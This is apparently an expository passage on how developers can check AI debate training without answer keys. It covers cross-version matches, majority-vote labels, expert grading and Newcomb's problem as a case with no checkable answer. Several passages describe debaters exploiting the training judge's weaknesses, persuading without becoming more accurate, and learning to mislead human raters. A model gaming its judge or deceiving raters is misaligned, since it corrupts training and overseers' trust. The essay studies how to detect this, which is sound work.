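A developer can also measure progress by having saved versions of the model debate one another. Kenton and colleagues did this with versions spaced 5% of the training run apart. The matches showed when the debaters had stopped learning, and gave no clear sign that they were cycling through the same tactics.

Matches between neighbouring versions can miss a slow cycle. Suppose a critic learns tactic A, then B, which beats A, then C, which beats B. It then returns to A, which beats C. Each version beats the one before it, so the record looks like steady progress. Only a match between versions far apart would show that the latest critic is no better than the first. This check doesn't need an answer key, but it requires running more debates.

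These matches cannot detect errors in the judge, because the same judge decides all of them. In Zhou's experiment, the final model would have easily beaten its earlier version, though its answers were no more accurate.

Matches between earlier and later versions are more informative when they are also judged by a model not used as the judge in training. If later versions beat earlier ones with the training judge but not with the other, they have probably learned the training judge's weaknesses. Arnesen and colleagues made this comparison with GPT-4o as the second judge. It can expose tricks that work on one judge, but Zhou's wrong answers would have passed several judges.

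### Agreement as the label

Some researchers use no judge and treat the debaters' agreement as the correct answer. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate cooperatively by answering a question, reading one another's reasoning and answering again. The majority answer becomes the label, and training raises the probability of responses that reached it relative to those that did not.

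Training on the group's own majority answers worked surprisingly well on small models. With Llama 8B on competition mathematics, the group's majority answer was right 32.8% of the time before training, 44.8% after training on majority answers, and 48.6% after the same training on the answer key. On grade-school problems, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 84.2% with majority answers and to 83.2% with the key. Samanta and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable, though they needed the key to establish this.

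Majority answers helped even though the model was usually wrong, because wrong answers to a mathematics problem tend to differ. If three copies answer 12, 12 and 47, the two that agree are more likely to be right than any one copy picked at random. A question with only two possible answers offers no such protection. If each copy is right with probability p, and the copies err independently, the majority of three is right with probability

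3p² − 2p³

which is 78% when p is 70%, but only 22% when p is 30%. Copies of one model are also unlikely to err independently, since they learned from the same data.

Agreement is a poor measure of progress. After training, the share of grade-school problems on which all three copies of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed rose from 13.4% to 43.4%. Accuracy also rose, but a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would have reached 100% agreement. The method catches slips that only one copy makes, but it strengthens any mistake that most of them share. The limitations Samanta and colleagues list include amplified bias and the need for a model that is already fairly competent.

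In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) trained models on records of their own debates without reference answers, and measured an average gain of 8.92% on a hard set of arithmetic problems. In *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, four copies of a model propose answers, rank and criticise them, and then revise. A critique earns a reward if it leads another copy to a better revision, which discourages empty criticism. The researchers tested this on creative writing, health advice, research planning and harder reasoning, and report results close to those of training on true labels. But with no outside judge, the copies themselves decide which revisions are better, so a revision could count as an improvement only because it suits a taste they all share.

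### Experts and later outcomes

Specialists are the most obvious substitute for an answer key, and their errors probably differ from the judge's more than another model's would. A developer could have physicians grade a random sample of clinical trial plans at each stage of a training run. This would catch plans that sound rigorous to a language model but that no hospital could carry out. The plans have to come from the current model, as with any labelled sample.

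Human judges can be misled too. In the study of debates about scientific developments, the judges were not specialists. The best arrangement, in which groups combined their opinions by weighted voting, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, which still left about a third of the answers wrong. Judges who were very confident after the debate were more often right, so a developer could use confidence to decide which verdicts to trust. But nobody had trained these debaters to persuade people, and Zhou cites earlier work in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead their raters.

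A developer can reduce this risk by using experts' grades only to check the model and never to set its reward. If the grades set the reward, a few mistakes in them could multiply, as in the problems that Lechner and colleagues constructed.

Some questions that have no answer today will have one later. A trial plan may predict how many patients will drop out, and the trial will show whether the prediction was right. Persuasive writing cannot change that result, so comparing predictions with outcomes reveals any drift that makes the predictions worse. Outcomes arrive too late to stop a training run that takes a few weeks, unless the developer uses trials that finished after the model's training data ended. They also reveal much less about the quality of a trial's design than about the accuracy of its predictions, because a well-designed trial of a useless drug will fail and a badly designed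 one may succeed by luck.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, is a hard case for all six substitutes because the disagreement about it does not come from missing facts. A person can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

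Evidential decision theory recommends the choice that is the best evidence of a good outcome. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box leads on average to 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both to 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the person should take one box. Under causal decision theory, only what the choice can cause matters. The person should take both boxes, because the money is already in place and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds.

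The book review *Newcomb's Problem* quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who introduced the puzzle in 1969 and found that people divided almost evenly, each side thinking that "the opposing half is just being silly". Later figures depend heavily on who answers. In 1974, after Martin Gardner wrote about the puzzle in Scientific American, 652 readers sent in their answers. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the views of 1,071 professional philosophers in 2020, after excluding 714 who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* gives the breakdown for 48 specialists in decision theory.

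| Group | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2020 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 21% | 73% |
| Scientific American readers, 1974 | 74% | 26% |

(The other philosophers gave some different answer, such as being undecided.)

Suppose a developer trains debaters on this question with a judge that accepts 60% of arguments for two boxes and 50% of arguments for one. If the proposer starts out giving each answer half the time, arguments for two boxes earn 0.05 more than the average reward and arguments for one box earn 0.05 less. Training amplifies this small difference until the proposer almost always answers "two boxes". If the judge had leaned the other way, training would have produced the opposite answer. The developer cannot use any of the six substitutes to determine whether the answer is right.

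**Known answers.** The developer could mix in puzzles on which the two theories agree. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch. According to *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023), both theories recommend switching. These puzzles would show whether the model still handles probabilities correctly, but not whether training has pushed it unfairly towards one theory, because both theories give the same answers.

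If the judge prefers two boxes in Newcomb's problem, the developer can consult a stronger model, but this shows only whether the two judges lean the same way.

**A judge could answer the question first**, for example by writing "two boxes", and then accept only that answer. Training would copy the judge's opinion directly, as happened with the faulty program for reading durations, but no hidden test would reveal a mistake.

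Matches between versions of the model might show that it has settled on taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem and defends that answer well. A developer could learn more by repeating the training run several times. If some runs settled on one box and others on two, the answer would depend on chance, and the developer would know not to rely on it. If all the runs agreed, the cause could still be the judge's leaning toward that answer.

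One substitute for an answer key is agreement among copies of the model. If each copy chooses two boxes in Newcomb's problem 60% of the time, the majority of three copies chooses them about 65% of the time. Training on the majority answer would push the share of whichever answer started slightly ahead towards 100%.

**Experts.** On Newcomb's problem, a developer who always followed the majority of decision theorists would train the model to recommend two boxes, while one who followed the magazine's readers would train it to recommend one. Specialists may deserve more weight, but Bourget and Chalmers (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023) do not offer their survey as a guide to philosophical truth, because they think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth. Waiting for experts to agree may not help either, since support for most positions shifted by less than two points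 among the philosophers who took both the 2009 and 2020 surveys.

An experiment wouldn't settle Newcomb's problem, because both sides expect the same result and disagree about what it implies for rational choice. If someone built a reliable predictor and let thousands of people play, those who took one box would leave much richer. Defenders of taking both boxes reply that the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose badly, and that each of the winners would have had another $1,000 by taking both.

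### What can be checked in a debate about the boxes

The choice of decision theory in Newcomb's problem can't be checked, but a debate about the problem still contains many claims that are true or false, including claims about what each theory recommends. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* sets out formal models from which a reader can derive each theory's recommendation, and states the assumptions that make the theories disagree. If a debater argues that evidential decision theory favours two boxes when the predictor is 99% reliable, a program can do the calculation and reject the claim.

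The check depends on an exact statement of the problem. In a variant with two transparent boxes, the person can see whether the million is there. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) specifies that the predictor has filled the second box only if it predicted that the person would take just that box upon seeing it. In the other paper's model of a transparent version, evidential decision theory still recommends taking one box, a result the paper calls perhaps surprising. A critic who expects the theory to recommend both boxes once the money is visible may be using a different model. The debaters would have to state their assumptions before a program could determine which of them had made a mistake.

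Quotations and reported facts are easier to check. A program can look up whether Nozick wrote the words a debater attributes to him, as Radhakrishnan's program did with quotations from stories. It can also catch a debater who claims that most philosophers take both boxes, when only 39% of those surveyed did, or who cites the 73% figure for decision theorists as if it applied to all philosophers.

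Asking a model related questions can test whether its answers are consistent. In the smoking-lesion problem, smoking does not cause cancer, but a hidden condition causes both cancer and a liking for smoking. In the formal model, evidential decision theory recommends not smoking, because smoking is evidence of the condition, and causal decision theory recommends smoking for a person who enjoys it. If a model takes one box in Newcomb's problem because that choice is good evidence that the box contains a million dollars, but then chooses to smoke because smoking cannot cause cancer, it has changed its principle and has to give a reason for treating the cases differently.

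The developer could build the reward from these checks. The judge would decide only whether the critic had found an invalid step, a false quotation or an unexplained inconsistency, not how many boxes to take. The judge might still be more forgiving of arguments for the answer it prefers, but the developer can measure this without knowing the right answer. The developer could take sound arguments for each choice, insert the same arithmetic mistake into both, and compare how often the judge notices it in each. Gozel validated the hidden tests in a similar way, writing sixteen deliberately broken programs and finding that the tests rejected fifteen.

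Suppose the judge rejects 80% of the flawed arguments for two boxes and 50% of the flawed arguments for one box. Training would then reward bad arguments for one box more often than bad arguments for two boxes, and the developer could see this from the planted mistakes alone. The developer would have to keep measuring during training, because debaters may learn to make mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

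These checks don't show whether a person should choose the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome or the act that has the best effects. Two debaters can each reason validly from one of these principles, quote accurately and answer the smoking question consistently, and still disagree about how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem. The developer could therefore reward the model for stating which principle its answer depends on, regardless of how many boxes it recommends.
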